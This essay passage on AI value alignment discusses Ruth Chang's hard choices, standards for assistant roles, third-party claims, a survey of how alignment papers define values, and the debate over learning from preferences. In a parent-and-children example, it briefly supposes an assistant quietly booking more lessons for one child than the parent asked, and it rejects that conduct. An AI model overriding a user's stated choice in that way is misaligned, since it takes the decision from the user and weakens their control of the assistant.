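Sometimes the parent has no answer to give. Suppose that Ann could win a place at a music school, but only if Ben gives up his lessons. The parent may find neither option better, and one extra lesson for Ben might not settle the matter, as it would if the two were exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls such options "on a par", which means that people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. (She is not the Chang who argued with Kaplow and Shavell about fairness.)

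According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang thinks most AI systems rest on the mistaken assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She and her colleagues are developing systems that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. For example, if two job candidates were on a par, meaning that none of those three relations held between them, the system would alert the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values mattered most, and its decision would affect how the algorithm evaluated later candidates. The project was to last one year and use toy models, so it can show at most that the idea works in simple cases.

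In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that people should resolve hard choices through commitment. She means something a person does in making the choice, whereas Sen's commitments are motives the person may have had all along. A parent with a settled principle may therefore not face a hard choice in her sense, however much they give up to follow it.

It is unclear how a system would recognise a hard choice. It could give each option a range of utilities instead of a single number, a possibility Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. If equal lessons score between 17 and 23 and the music school scores between 15 and 25, the ranges overlap and the system leaves the options unranked. Adding 1 to both ends of the first range still leaves them unranked, as it should if the options are on a par. But a range can also be wide because the system knows too little about the family. Chang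 insists that uncertainty is a different problem from a hard choice, and an overlap does not show which one the system faces.

She also argues that how the options compare never justifies settling a hard choice by tossing a coin, though an outside reason such as saving time might. A parent who tosses a coin to give both children a chance has a much better reason than saving time, so developers should not forbid the assistant outright from using coin tosses.

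### The assistant's role and the children's claims

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow agreed standards for their roles, rather than target the parent's preferences. They suggest that a good assistant helps people make hard choices well but leaves the decision to them, without assuming it knows what they want. It also puts people's values ahead of their passing requests, and respects other people.

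Such an assistant would tell the parent that Ann learns faster. If the parent still wanted five lessons for each child, it would book them, and would not quietly book eight for Ann even though that would do more good.

The right standards for an assistant may differ from those for a person. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people sometimes judged humans and AI systems differently. For example, people might admire a mother who refuses to favour her gifted child but object to an assistant that imposed the same rule on every family.

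The children do not use the assistant, but its decisions affect them. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) hold that assistants must respond appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. They think the principles for doing so should come from fair deliberation in society and include laws, norms and ethical standards.

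When an objection is treated as a claim rather than a loss of welfare, its strength doesn't depend only on how upset the person is. Ben has a strong claim not to take lessons he hates, and a much weaker claim to stop Ann from taking hers, even if both would upset him equally. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that most users might enjoy a language model that could produce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. Weighing claims also makes it easier to avoid double counting, because the parent's wish for Ann to do well is not a further claim on top of Ann's own. However, "responding appropriately" is not a formula, so developers would find it harder to test than a sum of welfare.

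### What alignment researchers mean by values

Many researchers never say which target they have in mind. To find out how common this is, Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training AI systems and found 576 papers that cited them. They ranked these by citation count and kept 94 that dealt with value alignment in more than a passing way. Two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

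They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values. Of the papers, 82 percent used preferences to represent values, while only 9 percent based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87 percent, and 91 percent did not specify which group's values the system should follow.

The choice of papers partly explains these results. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title, so papers that cite them are especially likely to use preferences. The sample also stops in 2024.

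The readers also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper defined value 75 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could have been chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was only 0.22. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 86 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 percent, but their figures for individual questions average about 70 percent.

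### The case for learning from preferences

Defenders of preferentism, the view that AI systems should learn and satisfy human preferences, can accept most of what its critics say about commitments. If a preference is a total evaluation, it can include equality, promises and anything else the parent cares about. Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models can technically represent concern for others and respect for norms. On this view, the assistant that booked ten lessons for Ann estimated the parent's preferences poorly and needs a better estimate.

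Preferentists can also say that choices are harder to fake than statements. Anyone can claim to treat their children equally, but many parents in Malawi gave up money to do it. A parent who favours Ann may sincerely describe this as nurturing talent. People asked about their values often answer with slogans, and Edelman and colleagues note that a phrase like "Family Values" may express loyalty to a political group. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, past choices also predicted people's decisions slightly better than written instructions did. Preferentists also do not have to decide which of a person's concerns count as values, whereas a designer of thick models might filter out a sincere religious rule as mere ideology.

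The critics' best reply is that a richer total evaluation still requires assumptions about what people are likely to care about. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, a utility function that may depend on anything can fit any record of choices. Developers need these assumptions even to choose their questions. Edelman and colleagues observe that to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that integrity shows up in choices between truth and kindness, or in promises kept under pressure.

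Choices can also be misleading evidence of what people value. A man who puts his career before his family makes the same choices whether he is ambitious or under pressure from others. Someone who wants to feel close to friends may spend the evening scrolling, and an app that learns from that choice will offer more to scroll through.

Preferentism seems stronger for choices that people make often and can easily correct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for buying groceries or planning a trip, because people readily trade off cost against quality or time against comfort. An assistant that books lessons every term at similar prices could simply learn that this parent wants five each.

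The critics' case is stronger when the situation is new or when other people stand to lose. Watching the parent over any number of ordinary terms will not show what they would do about the music school, and the parent's total evaluation does not show how much Ben would lose. Asking for reasons gives the assistant some evidence in such cases, though it should treat the answer as a hypothesis. If a parent says that nothing could justify favouring one child, and then gives Ann every lesson when the music school makes an offer, the assistant should trust the stated rule less. But it should not conclude that the parent was insincere, because people sometimes break rules that they sincerely hold.
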